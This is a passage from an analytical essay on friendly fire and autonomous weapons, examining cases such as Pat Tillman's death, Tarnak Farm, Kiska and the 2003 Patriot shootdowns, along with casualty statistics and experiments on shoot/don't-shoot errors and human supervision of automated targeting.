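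The second group's lead vehicle came out of the canyon at dusk. Its squad leader saw a man on the ridge firing an AK-47, took him for one of the ambushers and shot him. The other men on the vehicle followed their leader's fire and shot at the ridge. Their driver recognised friendly troops and shouted a warning, but the shooting went on.

O'Neal, a soldier who came under fire from his own platoon, told investigators that Tillman threw a smoke grenade to identify them and that the firing stopped for a moment. The two men thought the others had recognised them and stood up. But the vehicle had only moved to a new position, and its crew opened fire again, killing Tillman. The crew also shot and wounded the platoon leader and his radio operator.

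The squad leader correctly saw a man who was not an American firing a rifle associated with the enemy from high ground, minutes after an ambush. The problem was the same as in the farmhouse example, this time with a canyon in between. A working radio could have prevented the mistake, and the driver's warning might have cut it short.

If that vehicle had carried a robot with a return-fire rule, the robot would very probably have shot the Afghan too, and sooner. Recognising the rifle by its sound would have made that mistake more likely, because the Afghan ally was the one with the AK-47.

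The second burst is harder to attribute to such a rule. O'Neal said he and Tillman were signalling, not shooting, when the vehicle's crew fired again. A machine that engaged only the source of incoming fire would have had no target once the Afghan was dead. The soldiers kept firing because their leader had identified the ridge as an enemy position. The rule might therefore have spared Tillman, unless the machine's first burst, aimed at a man close beside him, had already hit him.

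If the robot had been on the ridge, it would have come under machine-gun fire from a vehicle full of Rangers, easily located the source and fired into the vehicle. Tillman, who was under the same fire, worked out who was shooting and used smoke to signal that he was friendly.

### Tarnak Farm, April 2002

Two years earlier, Canadian infantry were holding a night live-fire exercise at Tarnak Farm, a former al-Qaeda training camp near Kandahar. Two American F-16s were passing overhead at the end of a long patrol. Major Harry Schmidt, flying one of them, saw flashes and streaks of light on the ground and concluded that someone was firing at the aircraft.

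Schmidt asked the controllers for permission to fire his cannon, and they told him to stand by. Major William Umbach, the flight leader, said over the radio that they should make sure the troops weren't friendly. The controllers then told Schmidt to hold fire. He replied that he could see men on a road and what looked like artillery firing at the aircraft, and that he was attacking in self-defence. He dropped a 500-pound laser-guided bomb, which killed four Canadians and wounded eight. The controllers' warning that friendly troops were there arrived just too late.

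Canadian and joint American-Canadian boards of inquiry put the main blame on the pilots, who could have left the area instead of turning back to attack. The Canadians had been shooting at targets on the ground, so the tracers that Schmidt saw were no threat to aircraft at that height. In 2004 an Air Force general found Schmidt guilty of dereliction of duty. Schmidt maintained that he had believed the pilots were under attack, and his defence stressed that nobody had told them about the exercise.

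At Tarnak Farm, unlike at the canyon, the first mistake was about where the shots were going. Schmidt saw gunfire and wrongly inferred that it was coming towards him, a kind of error that better sensors can remedy. A weapon that accurately measured the paths of the shots would have found that they weren't coming towards it, so it would have had no target under a return-fire rule. A cruder weapon that treated bright flashes below as incoming fire would have attacked without first talking to anyone.

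Waiting would also have put the pilots at little extra risk, because the F-16s were fast and high and could have defended themselves by flying away. Attacking at once therefore had almost no benefit, so under the break-even ratio from the previous section, even a small probability that the people below were friends should have stopped the attack.

Schmidt invoked self-defence, a right that higher commanders cannot remove, after hearing "hold fire". Programmers would have to decide in advance whether an autonomous weapon should do the same. If a return-fire rule outranks an order to hold fire, the weapon will repeat Schmidt's decision whenever its sensors mistake friendly troops for attackers. If the order outranks the rule, a controller who doesn't know the situation can stop the weapon from returning fire under a real attack. For an unmanned weapon with nobody to protect, giving the order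 priority seems clearly better, because the worst result is a lost machine.

### Kiska, August 1943

On August 15, 1943, a force of more than 34,000 American and Canadian troops began landing on Kiska, an Aleutian island that the Japanese had occupied the year before and had left in late July under cover of fog. The troops still expected to meet thousands of Japanese soldiers, and had good reason to fear them because the garrison on nearby Attu had fought almost to the last man three months earlier.

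The Japanese radio had gone silent and aerial photographs showed little activity, which suggested that the island was empty, but some pilots still reported anti-aircraft fire. The commanders went ahead with the landing, partly because they thought it would be good practice if the island was empty.

Patrols then moved through fog and wind over ground they didn't know. They saw shapes, heard shots and fired. *Guarding the United States and Its Outposts* (Conn, Engelman and Fairchild, 1964), an official Army history, reports that the only gunfire was between friendly troops. Partly for that reason, the force ashore had 21 dead and 121 sick and wounded in the first four days. These figures aren't a count of fratricide, because they also include casualties from other causes, such as mines and booby traps.

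All the incoming fire on Kiska was friendly, so a robot that shot back would have fired on its own side every time, even if it detected, located and answered every shot perfectly. Because *p*, the friendly share of incoming fire, was 1, the break-even ratio (1 − *p*)/*p* was zero, and no benefit from shooting back quickly could have justified the rule.

Nobody on the ground knew this. A soldier who reasoned from the briefing would have put *p* near zero, and hearing other patrols fight would have seemed to confirm that the Japanese were there. An engineer with excellent data from Attu could have made the same mistake, because the data would have supported a rule of shooting back at once, which would have failed completely on the next island.

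A scouting party might have found the camps empty before the main landing, and daylight or a gap in the fog would have shown the patrols who they were facing. The sound of the guns might also have revealed the mistake, because nobody on the island was firing a Japanese weapon, though the same check would have failed with Tillman's Afghan ally.

The losses were small for a force of that size, which suggests that most of the exchanges ended quickly. People took cover, ran out of targets, or realised their mistake. Whether robots would have stopped as soon depends on their programming, and a bare return-fire rule has no exception for cases where the target might be friendly.

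### What the accounts leave out

Soldiers' memories of a fight are less reliable than their confidence suggests. In *Accuracy of Eyewitness Memory for Persons Encountered during Exposure to Highly Intense Stress* (2004), Morgan, Hazlett, Doran and colleagues tested more than 500 US military personnel at a survival school, where trainees undergo realistic mock captivity. Only about 30% could pick their interrogator out of a live line-up after a high-stress interrogation, compared with about 62% after a low-stress one. The trainees had spent at least half an hour face to face with the interrogator, whereas a gunner looking at a ridge at dusk has only a few seconds.

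Interviewers can also introduce errors. Scharre's book repeats a claim by the Army historian S. L. A. Marshall, who said that his interviews with soldiers fresh from the front in the Second World War showed that only 15 to 20% of them fired at the enemy. The historian Roger Spiller, in *S.L.A. Marshall and the Ratio of Fire* (1988), found little sign that Marshall had collected the data for this figure. The claim would matter here if it were true, because a robot that always returned fire would behave very differently from soldiers who mostly don't, but it is better left out of the argument.

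Official investigators can compare witnesses' accounts, and at Tarnak Farm they also had cockpit recordings. But an investigation depends on someone recognising that there is a case to investigate. The Army at first let Tillman's family and the public believe that the enemy had killed him, and told them otherwise only about five weeks later. Tillman was famous, and his family kept pressing for answers. A similar death of an unknown soldier might stay in the records as enemy action.

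Claims of self-defence are especially hard to examine because the soldier is often the only witness to what he or she believed. Military and civilian lawyers told Gaston that investigators in Afghanistan tended to defer to soldiers' perceptions of a threat. Gaston was concerned with accountability for harm to civilians, but the same deference would also hide cases in which soldiers mistook friendly forces for the enemy.

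The best-documented cases are also unusual. At Tarnak Farm, an American bomb killed Canadian soldiers, and at Kiska, a large Allied force fought with no enemy present. These cases became well known because they were so unusual. They help in studying how a mistake develops, but they are a poor guide to how often it happens.

The largest gap in the record is cases where someone holds fire and nothing happens, because these usually produce no report and leave nothing to investigate. *He Didn't Blow Us Up*, an ethnographic study, describes one such case from a soldier it calls Kelly. A car kept coming towards her group, but the man who could have shot at it didn't, for reasons Kelly didn't know or didn't explain. The car drove past. Back at the base, she and a friend prayed together because they felt they had barely escaped death.

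Scharre heard of another case from an Army colonel whose soldiers had surprised a group of insurgents in Baghdad. The insurgents threw down their weapons and ran, and the Americans let them go. The colonel was furious and told Scharre that an autonomous weapon would have fired. The story got around only because of that anger. The soldiers' restraint probably spared enemies who would fight again.

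These missing cases bias the evidence in more than one direction. If soldiers often hold fire on a friend and then recognise him, the investigated disasters make human judgement look worse than it is, and a machine that never hesitates would do more harm than a comparison with those disasters suggests. But some soldiers must also have died because they held fire on real attackers, and their deaths were recorded as ordinary losses to the enemy. There is also no inquiry when a patrol shoots back at once, hits the enemy and returns safely.

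## How often people shoot their own side

For much of the twentieth century, military writers put friendly fire at about 2% of casualties. In *Friendly Fire*, David Sa'adah, a colonel and doctor in the US Army Surgeon General's office, calls that number nonsense and puts the real one at five, possibly ten, times as high. The dispute matters for autonomous weapons because they would be an improvement if they shot friendly troops less often than soldiers do in the same situations.

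### Counting casualties

Ordinary casualty reports seldom record whose bullet hit a soldier, but in a few campaigns Army doctors worked this out by examining wounds, interviewing survivors or carrying out autopsies. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Who Goes There* (1993), a study for the US Congress, compares their results with the official count from the 1991 Gulf War.

| Campaign | Deaths from friendly fire | Wounded by friendly fire |
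|---|---|---|
| New Georgia and Burma, 1943–44 | 13 of 99 (13%) | 36 of 254 (14%) |
| Bougainville, 1944 | 60 of 392 (15%) | 149 of 1,386 (11%) |
| Bougainville, autopsies only | 22 of 91 (24%) | – |
| Vietnam, 1967–68, autopsies only | 51 of 500 (10%) | – |
| Gulf War, 1991 | 35 of 148 (24%) | 72 of 467 (15%) |

The Vietnam figure is probably too low. It covers only four kinds of weapon that almost only American and allied troops had, such as the M16 rifle and the Claymore mine, so it leaves out friendly-fire deaths from other weapons. The 1991 figure is a little high by a strict definition, since it includes seven Marines killed by a missile that malfunctioned in flight. If those seven deaths were not counted as friendly fire, the share would be 19%.

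Better evidence tends to raise the count of friendly fire. During the Second World War, American warships fired shells containing coloured dye so that each crew could identify its own splashes. After a night battle off Guadalcanal, the crew of the cruiser *Atlanta* found 19 hits marked with the green dye of another American cruiser. In the 1991 Gulf War, only American tanks fired depleted-uranium rounds, which left traces on whatever they struck. Without the dye or the uranium, investigators might have attributed some of this damage to the enemy.

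In major combat in Iraq in 2003, friendly fire accounted for 19 of 109 US casualties, or 17%, according to CNA (2018), a research organisation that analyses military operations for the US government. The total is so small that it presumably covers only the dead. The share seems lower than in 1991, but with numbers this small the difference could easily be chance. A single incident can also change the share substantially. CNA describes an air attack at Nasiriyah that killed at least ten Marines, and if the 19 include ten from that attack, friendly fire caused only 9 of the other 99 casualties.

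So 2% looks much too low, at least for American forces. The Office of Technology Assessment thought 15 to 20% might be normal. That is a reasonable guess, although the older surveys cover only a few units, some of them defending jungle perimeters.

### Why a share of casualties misleads

Suppose an army kills 20 of its own soldiers in each of two wars. In one, a weak enemy kills another 60, so friendly fire accounts for 25% of the army's deaths. In the other, a strong enemy kills 980, so friendly fire accounts for 2%. The soldiers may have been equally careful in both wars.

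*Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification* (Bryant and Smith, 2011) cites an estimate that friendly fire caused nearly 80% of British casualties in the 1991 Gulf War. American aircraft killed nine British soldiers in their armoured vehicles, and Britain lost few others. One explanation for the high share is that the war was short and one-sided, so Iraqi forces inflicted very few losses. But Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that some experts thought friendly fire might still have caused a large part of the losses in a longer ground war with several thousand casualties, because precision weapons had created new opportunities for it.

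*Avoiding Fratricide*, a chapter of the 1993 study, compares friendly-fire deaths with the losses that US forces inflicted on the enemy. The 35 Americans killed by friendly fire equal less than 0.2% of the 20,000 or more Iraqi dead. This comparison suits a war between equals, in which relative losses help decide who wins. When a country is almost sure to win, the number of its own soldiers who die matters more, so friendly fire's share of its own casualties is a better guide.

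Neither percentage is *p*, the friendly share of incoming fire, which decides whether a return-fire rule does more good than harm. The casualty share also depends on how deadly each side's fire is. If a friendly burst kills *k* times as many soldiers on average as an enemy burst, the friendly share of deaths *s* satisfies

*s*/(1 − *s*) = *k* × *p*/(1 − *p*).

With *s* at 24% and *k* at 1, *p* is also 24%. If friendly fire was five times as deadly, which is conceivable because American tanks were doing the shooting, *p* was only about 6%, and the break-even ratio from the earlier section would be about 16 rather than 3. The casualty counts don't show whether the 2% illustration was too optimistic, but they give no reason to think it was pessimistic.

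Many of these deaths also did not result from returning fire. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, Americans in 1991 often attacked quickly when they were in no immediate danger. But in one case that closely fits the rule, two American units were passing on either side of some Iraqi infantry at night when the Iraqis fired rocket-propelled grenades at one of them. Tank crews in the other unit mistook the explosions for gun flashes, returned fire and hit American vehicles.

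A designer would most like to know how often soldiers shoot when the person in front of them is a friend, but calculating that requires a count of the friends they met and didn't shoot. The US Army's National Training Center in California comes closer than any battlefield to providing the necessary data, because lasers and detectors record who "shoots" whom in mock battles. A RAND study of 83 battles there found that friendly direct fire caused at least 1% of the visiting side's vehicle losses. But the resident opposing force is so good that visiting units lose heavily, so friendly fire makes up a smaller share of their losses than it would against a weaker enemy.

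The centre's artillery figures are more useful because they are given as a share of missions. About 3.6% of missions hit friendly forces. Only about a third of missions hit anybody, so among the missions that hit anybody, roughly one in ten hit friendly forces.

### Failing to hold fire

In an experiment, researchers can count the friends people don't shoot. In *Friendly Fire and the Sustained Attention to Response Task* (Wilson, Head and colleagues, 2015), students with infrared guns cleared nine areas on one floor of a university building, where research assistants stood waiting. Assistants wearing hats were enemies, and the rest were friends. Each student went round the floor four times under each of three conditions, in which enemies made up 11%, 50% or 89% of the people they met.

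The students shot 3.6% of friends when enemies were rare, 4.8% when friends and enemies were equally common, and 23.5% when almost everyone was an enemy. The last figure is imprecise because only seven students' results counted and each met about four friends in that condition, but the increase was statistically significant.

A second experiment, with 13 students, gave a firmer result. Every four seconds, a masked person stepped into a doorway for about a second and a half, wearing a cap forwards if they were a friend or backwards if they were an enemy. Students shot 32.7% of the friends when 89% of the people were enemies, and 1.2% when 11% were. Wilson and colleagues think that repeated shooting prepares the next shot so strongly that people cannot always stop it in time. Students who shot faster also shot more friends, which fits this explanation. In a computer version that used digits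 in place of people, they responded to 55.4% of the rare digits they were meant to ignore.

These results also show that the share of people shot who were friends can be a misleading measure of how careful shooters are. With 180 appearances in each condition, the average student shot between six and seven friends when there were many enemies and about two when there were few. Yet friends made up about 4% of the people shot in the first condition and about 9% in the second. The share was higher in the second condition, even though the students were being more careful, because they shot far fewer people in total.

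A soldier's error rate seems to rise sharply when nearly everyone is an enemy, which is also when a return-fire rule looks safest. A machine's error rate therefore can't be compared with a single fixed rate for soldiers. Wilson, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2016), in *Go-stimuli proportion influences response strategy in a sustained attention to response task*, tested 30 people on computer tasks in which the proportion of signals calling for a response varied in more gradual steps, from 50% to 95%. People responded faster as the proportion rose.

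In the building experiment, the assistants aimed at each student and fired after about a second, whether they were playing friends or enemies. A robot that shot back at anyone who fired at it would have shot every friend. Because the students looked at the hats, they spared about three-quarters of the friends even in the hardest condition, despite having little or no experience with firearms.

Training people to stop a response may reduce friendly fire. In *Cognitive Training Can Reduce Civilian Casualties in a Simulated Shooting Environment*, Adam Biggs and colleagues studied people who shot civilians in a simulation, an error much like shooting a friend. Those who shot more civilians were worse at stopping a response, rather than more physically impulsive in general. Some volunteers then had three one-hour training sessions on two tasks that required stopping a response, according to the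 Association for Psychological Science's *Itchy Trigger Finger?* They tended to shoot fewer civilians afterwards, whereas people who practised visual search did not improve, according to the association's *Firearm Shooting Errors Could Be Reduced Through Cognitive Training*. This comparison makes it less likely that any kind of training would have had the same effect.

*Prior Mental Fatigue Impairs Marksmanship Decision Performance* reports that mental fatigue worsened the decisions of soldiers firing real carbines from a foxhole at pop-up targets. The comparison condition was a 49-minute documentary about trains. The evidence on distraction is less consistent. In *Real life does not always get in the way*, Edgar (2020) contrasts two experiments. In one, extra mental load left friendly-fire errors unchanged but made people worse at shooting the right targets. In the other, a similar load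 increased errors of the friendly-fire kind.

People also make mistakes when most of those they face are harmless. *Perception during use of force and the likelihood of firing* reports a close-combat test in which each of 24 participants met three role players. All 24 shot the armed attacker. Six also shot an unarmed person who behaved aggressively, and two shot an unarmed person who was passive. One participant did both, so seven of the 24 shot at least one unarmed person.

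### Shooting with an identification aid

Bryant and Smith tested two aids on 24 participants who played an infantry soldier in a computer simulation. One was a rifle-mounted IFF device that showed a blue light for a friend, and the other was a hand-held display of friendly positions. Participants hit more enemies and shot fewer friends with either aid than without one.

They used a standard method for separating two things that a plain error rate mixes up. *Sensitivity* is how well a person tells friends from enemies, and *bias* is how readily the person shoots at anybody. If *H* is the proportion of enemies shot and *F* the proportion of friends shot, sensitivity is

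*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*),

where *z* converts a proportion into a distance along the normal, or bell-shaped, curve. Someone who shoots everyone has a perfect record against enemies, but *H* and *F* are equal, so nothing in the shooting distinguishes the two sides. A return-fire robot would be in exactly this position in the students' building.

In a second experiment, again with 24 people, Bryant and Smith delayed the display of friendly positions by ten seconds. Participants shot significantly more friends, even when the experimenters had told them about the delay. They also became strongly inclined to shoot. Presumably they took an empty spot on the display to mean they could shoot, and knowing about the delay was not enough to correct this while someone was moving in front of them.

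*The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability* reports a similar problem with live ammunition. Twelve military police soldiers fired rifles fitted with an identification aid that was right either 100% or 60% of the time, while wearing goggles that dimmed their view to different degrees. The aid's reliability and the goggles both affected how many friendly targets the soldiers shot, and the effect of each depended on the other. Neither significantly affected how many threats they missed.

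Newer experiments replace the light on the rifle with advice from an AI. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants used an aircraft's wings and tail to judge whether it was friendly or hostile. In most trials, they then received a recommendation that they believed came from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

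Even in practice rounds with clear pictures and no time limit, the cadets were right only 77% of the time and the public 52%, barely better than chance.

Kahn and colleagues found that, in the easier trials with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's recommendation in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. These figures are low partly because the AI was often right. When the advice was wrong, the estimates were 8.3% and 18.2%, after adjusting for differences such as AI knowledge and practice scores. Both groups failed to take correct advice in about 45% of trials, though some of these people may simply have been confident in their first answer.

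Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain why the cadets were harder to mislead. But AI tools became far more familiar between 2022, when the public took the test, and 2025, when the cadets took it, and that may also explain the difference.

People resisted bad advice less well in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. The AI's feedback was random, yet it reduced participants' accuracy by about 20% in both experiments. Participants were less willing to reverse a judgement that someone was a civilian ally than a judgement that someone was an enemy, so a soldier who has already recognised a friend may be fairly hard to persuade to shoot. The danger is greater when the soldier has no opinion, or has already made the same mistake as the machine.

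### Does human error favour the machine?

At the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, many participants have argued that a person should make or approve the final decision to fire. CNA thinks this trusts human judgment too much. About half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan came from misidentification, in which someone mistook civilians for a threat and attacked them. CNA's argument also draws on the 2003 friendly-fire figure, since people made those decisions too.

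CNA's examples fit the experiments rather well. In Kunar province in 2011, soldiers mistook four girls cutting grass with sickles on a ridge for fighters preparing a position. The soldiers had come under attack every day for a week, so, like the students among many enemies, they had good reason to expect a target. But the students reacted too quickly, while a commander had time to consider this attack and approved it.

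CNA prefers decisions to be made earlier. From 2009, the international force in Afghanistan worked harder to learn what normal civilian life looked like in an area, and commanders planned alternatives before an operation, such as placing snipers so that troops would need less artillery or bombing. Soldiers then had fewer judgements to make under fire. Civilian casualties fell, and CNA found no apparent harm to the mission and no increase in friendly casualties from the changes.

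This is encouraging, but it does not isolate the effect of earlier decisions, because commanders changed guidance, training and planning together and no comparable force kept the old practices. The evidence also concerns harm to civilians rather than friendly fire. CNA says fratricide was the easier problem and had largely receded before the 2009 changes, partly because friendly units can share their positions and civilians usually can't.

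Human approval will not remove the risk, as CNA rightly says, but it can reduce it. Suppose a robot wrongly selects a friend in 5 of every 100 encounters with friendly troops, and its operator lets 30% of those mistakes through. The robot then shoots at friends in 1.5 of every 100 encounters instead of 5. Even a rather poor checker removes most of the errors, provided that the checker knows something the robot doesn't. An operator who sees only the same muzzle flash on a screen may approve nearly everything, and one who doesn't look at the available information, as happened with a Patriot battery in 2003, prevents no mistakes. Operators can also wrongly block fire, and many real attackers will go unanswered if operators resist correct advice anywhere near as often as Kahn's participants did.

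Whether human error is an argument for automation depends on why people err. People sometimes shoot because they are tired or fail to hold back in time, and a machine has neither problem. A machine with a camera and a rule about hats would very probably have made fewer mistakes than Wilson's students. Mistakes of that kind do support automation, or at least a machine that can block a shot.

Many friendly fire incidents result from poor coordination rather than misidentification. The Office of Technology Assessment reports an Army analysis of 58 direct-fire incidents from the Second World War, Korea and Vietnam, which attributes 45% to poor coordination and 26% to misidentifying the target. This fits poorly with CNAS's description of misidentification as a leading cause, although a unit in the wrong place is often misidentified as well. RAND looked more closely at 18 cases from the National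 Training Center. In half of them, knowing where a neighbouring unit was would have prevented the shooting, and in another third the shooter needed to know about a single stray vehicle. In the remaining sixth, friend and enemy were close together, and an identification device was the only sure remedy.

A robot without that information would be as badly off as the soldier. Either might do much better with it, so a fair comparison would give both the same information. CNA similarly recommends that states compare the rates of mistaken attacks by autonomous and other weapons. In *AI and Autonomy in War*, Lewis (2018) also argues for judging these weapons by outcomes such as fratricide and civilian deaths, and for looking at how AI could reduce them.

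People are bad at telling friend from enemy in a hurry, which is a reason to want a machine that does it better. The human record gives much weaker support to a return-fire rule, because a weapon that follows one shoots back without checking whether the shooter is a friend or an enemy.

### Outside the laboratory

Most of these experiments used people who were not soldiers. In *Can cognitive training improve shoot/don't-shoot performance?*, Hamilton, Lambert and colleagues criticize earlier training studies for using untrained people, simulated weapons or both, so they used live-fire exercises instead. The equipment does seem to matter. *Shoot or Don't Shoot?* notes that police cadets behaved more cautiously with live ammunition than they usually did with training weapons, so students with infrared guns may shoot too freely. Frightened soldiers may shoot even more freely, but experimenters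 cannot ethically test this by making people believe they are about to die.

A laboratory task also has to produce enough mistakes to measure. In Wilson's doorway task, a friend appeared about once every 36 seconds, while a soldier may go weeks without facing such a choice. Individual scores can still be crude. *Examining cognition in action* (2025) describes an augmented-reality drill with 25 people to shoot and 5 to spare, each visible for one second. Shooting one of the 5 lowers a participant's score for restraint by 20 percentage points.

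The tasks are also too simple. Every figure in the doorway wore a cap that correctly showed its side, and the experimenter knew the right answer. Nobody could shout, call on the radio or wait behind a wall for a better look, and friends who came under fire did not react.

The students also lost only a point for sparing an enemy, whereas a soldier who does so may be killed, along with the rest of the patrol. Soldiers may therefore sensibly accept a higher risk of shooting a friend than a student would.

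## The record of automated air defence

Air defence systems have the longest operational record of any weapons that use preset rules to classify what they detect and can attack based on the result. The US Army fielded Patriot, a mobile surface-to-air missile system, in 1984. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) reports that at least 89 militaries use air defence systems.

Bode and Watts catalogued 28 automated air defence systems. They argue that as militaries automated more tasks, operators went from actively controlling the weapons to passively supervising them. A psychologist working for the US Army came to a similar view of Patriot. The psychologist's view is useful support because Bode and Watts want a treaty on autonomous weapons, which could have influenced their choice of evidence.

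### From radar track to missile launch

Patriot's radar tracks an object, and its software compares the object's flight with stored criteria for different kinds of threat. If the object doesn't reply to an IFF query, that counts towards a hostile label. The software shows the result as an icon on a screen, as MIT Technology Review describes. The crew sit in a van and never see the object, so they start from the software's label.

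In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only after an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. An operator can also abort a missile in flight.

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he traces its automatic mode to an earlier system called Safeguard, which was designed to shoot down Soviet nuclear missiles at the edge of space. A computer could reasonably fight that whole battle once a person had authorized it. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where the airspace is much more crowded and ambiguous. Hawley calls its software "brittle", meaning that it cannot reliably handle unusual situations, and the automatic mode gave operators few chances to influence what it did.

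The Army first instructed Patriot crews not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraqi Scud missiles arrived too fast for crews to work through every step. There were anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but the Army was very pleased with the system after the war. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning about automatic mode, but it had no effect.

### The Tornado

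Shortly before midnight GMT on March 22, 2003, two British Tornado jets were returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. As the second began its descent, a Patriot battery's screen showed it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar transmissions, heading straight for the battery. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query and got no reply. The crew fired, killing the jet's pilot and navigator.

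The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British inquiry, states that the track met all the criteria for an anti-radiation missile and that the crew complied with the rules of engagement for self-defence against one. US Central Command, which ran the war, also concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board partly blamed the criteria. They were very broad because programmers had based them on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and the board thought they should have reflected what Iraq was known to have.

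This rule was better than a bare return-fire rule, because it included a question about identity. Unfortunately, a friend with a broken transponder doesn't answer either. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that produced no warning in the cockpit. Coalition aircraft also used a second, unencrypted IFF code, but the battery had not loaded it. (If the Tornado's whole IFF set had lost power, the second code might not have helped.)

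The battery also lacked other information because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. It reached its battalion headquarters through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery. The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was largely on its own, not that the machine fired by itself. The board thought that a crew with the wider air picture would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as a friendly aircraft with a faulty transponder.

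Accounts differ on how long the crew had. The Ministry of Defence gives about one minute, whereas Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gives less than 10 seconds. (MANPRINT is the Army's programme for fitting equipment to the people who use it.) The two figures may start from different moments. The difference matters because the British board thought the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. If the crew had a minute, waiting for part of it might have saved both airmen.

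### The F/A-18

A US Patriot missile killed Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot, on April 2, 2003, as he flew an F/A-18 near Karbala. He had written home that avoiding American Patriots was one of his top concerns over Iraq, UPI (2003) reported.

Commanders had already tried to prevent a repeat of the Tornado incident by keeping Patriot launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone had checked again. They left the batteries in automatic mode. On April 2 the system reported an incoming ballistic missile, and the tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley writes that the director only wanted to prepare. But with the batteries in automatic mode, readying the launchers removed the last obstacle to firing, and the first available launcher fired.

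In Hawley's reconstruction, electromagnetic interference created a false ballistic missile track. The interceptor was a PAC-3, a newer type of Patriot missile that switches on its own seeker near the end of its flight, and the seeker found White's aircraft instead. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that CENTCOM's published summary instead found that two batteries had misidentified the jet as an Iraqi missile and that soldiers had violated launch procedures. If Hawley is right, better software for telling jets from missiles might not have saved White, because the original track was not a jet.

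On either account, the track met the rule for engaging ballistic missiles. The director had either forgotten or never known that the batteries were in automatic mode. Once the launchers were ready, the only decision left was whether to abort the missile in flight. An Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not aborting it. Hawley considered this hindsight, and I would not put much faith in a safeguard that requires someone to notice an unintended launch, work out what has gone wrong and abort the missile before it arrives.

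### The F-16 and the Patriot radar

In the third incident of the invasion, an American fighter fired first, attacking a Patriot radar because a Patriot system had mistakenly tracked it, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*. The attack killed no one. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, reports that the battery was "believed to be an enemy surface-to-air missile system".

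The F-16 pilot's rule was reasonable, but the pilot did not know whose radar it was. A missile radar that locks on to an aircraft may be about to guide a missile to it, and the pilot may have only seconds to act. In the Los Angeles Times article *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*, Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, said the pilot "did the right thing".

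Of the three cases, this is the closest to the night scene with the lost patrol. One friendly system treated another as a target, and the other responded to a real threat from its own side. The exchange stopped after one reply, but it could have continued, because an anti-radiation missile fired by an aircraft at a Patriot meets the battery's criteria for self-defence, and this time the label would be correct.

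### Two mistakes in eleven engagements

American Patriot units carried out 11 engagements during the invasion. Nine were against Iraqi ballistic missiles, and the other two destroyed the Tornado and the F/A-18, so 18% of the engagements were friendly fire. The Defense Science Board judged eight of the nine missile engagements successful and the ninth probably successful. None of the nine Iraqi missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces.

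Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so the two mistakes amount to roughly one friendly aircraft shot down for every 20,000 flights, an error rate of 0.005%. Even this tiny rate produced a large share of mistaken shots, because there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. To keep fratricides to 1% of engagements while still engaging all nine missiles, Patriot would have had to make no more than one mistake in about 450,000 flights.

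Patriot had nine enemy engagements and two friendly ones, so the break-even ratio from the earlier section is 4.5. Patriot may well pass this test, since one ballistic missile landing on a crowded camp can kill far more than three people. But all nine successes came from the rule against ballistic missiles. The rule against anti-radiation missiles is more like a return-fire rule, because an apparent attack on the battery triggers it, and its only engagement killed the Tornado's crew. One case is too few to estimate a rate, but it fits what happened on Kiska, where there were no attackers to fire back at.

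### Why the crews did not catch the mistakes

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, asked how to make operators vigilant at the right moment after "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom". Hawley's team spent that summer and autumn reading the investigators' documents, interviewing people and watching crews train.

They found that the trouble had begun years earlier. Designers had automated what they could and left the rest to the operators, without working out whether people could do it. Operational tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified tracks, but developers never fully fixed this, and the crews' training did not cover it. After the 1991 war, the Army cut that training and assigned less experienced people to operate the system. It taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system without question.

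The Army's board of inquiry criticised the training for its "rote drills". According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had also weakened the officers' ability to keep track of everything else in the air. Soldiers in an infantry squad have at least heard the shots themselves when they start a drill, but a Patriot crew had only the icon, and their training gave them little reason to doubt it.

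Hawley concludes that a badly trained crew makes an automated weapon fully automatic in practice, whichever mode it is in. He also doubts that anyone can supervise such a system reliably, because people are poor at watching for hours while nothing happens and then taking over in seconds. He had been warning the Army about this since 1992, so he had some stake in being right, and two shootdowns are not enough to separate the effect of training from that of bad software or missing IFF codes. But later tests support him. When the Army tested upgraded software a few years after the war, similar fratricides still occurred far too often.

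### What the Army changed

After White's death, the Air Force, which controls Patriot units' engagements, took away their authority to fire without specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a battery to ask permission, so the new rule in effect took Patriot out of service. Patriot units did not fire again during the invasion, and by luck no more missiles came.

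The longer-term changes were less drastic. The Army added oversight to the chain of command for firing decisions, included incidents like those of 2003 in training, and taught crews how to question the system's labels. The British inquiry's reviewer recommended an IFF check for every aircraft after take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. The Defense Science Board wanted safe return corridors for aircraft and more control for Patriot operators.

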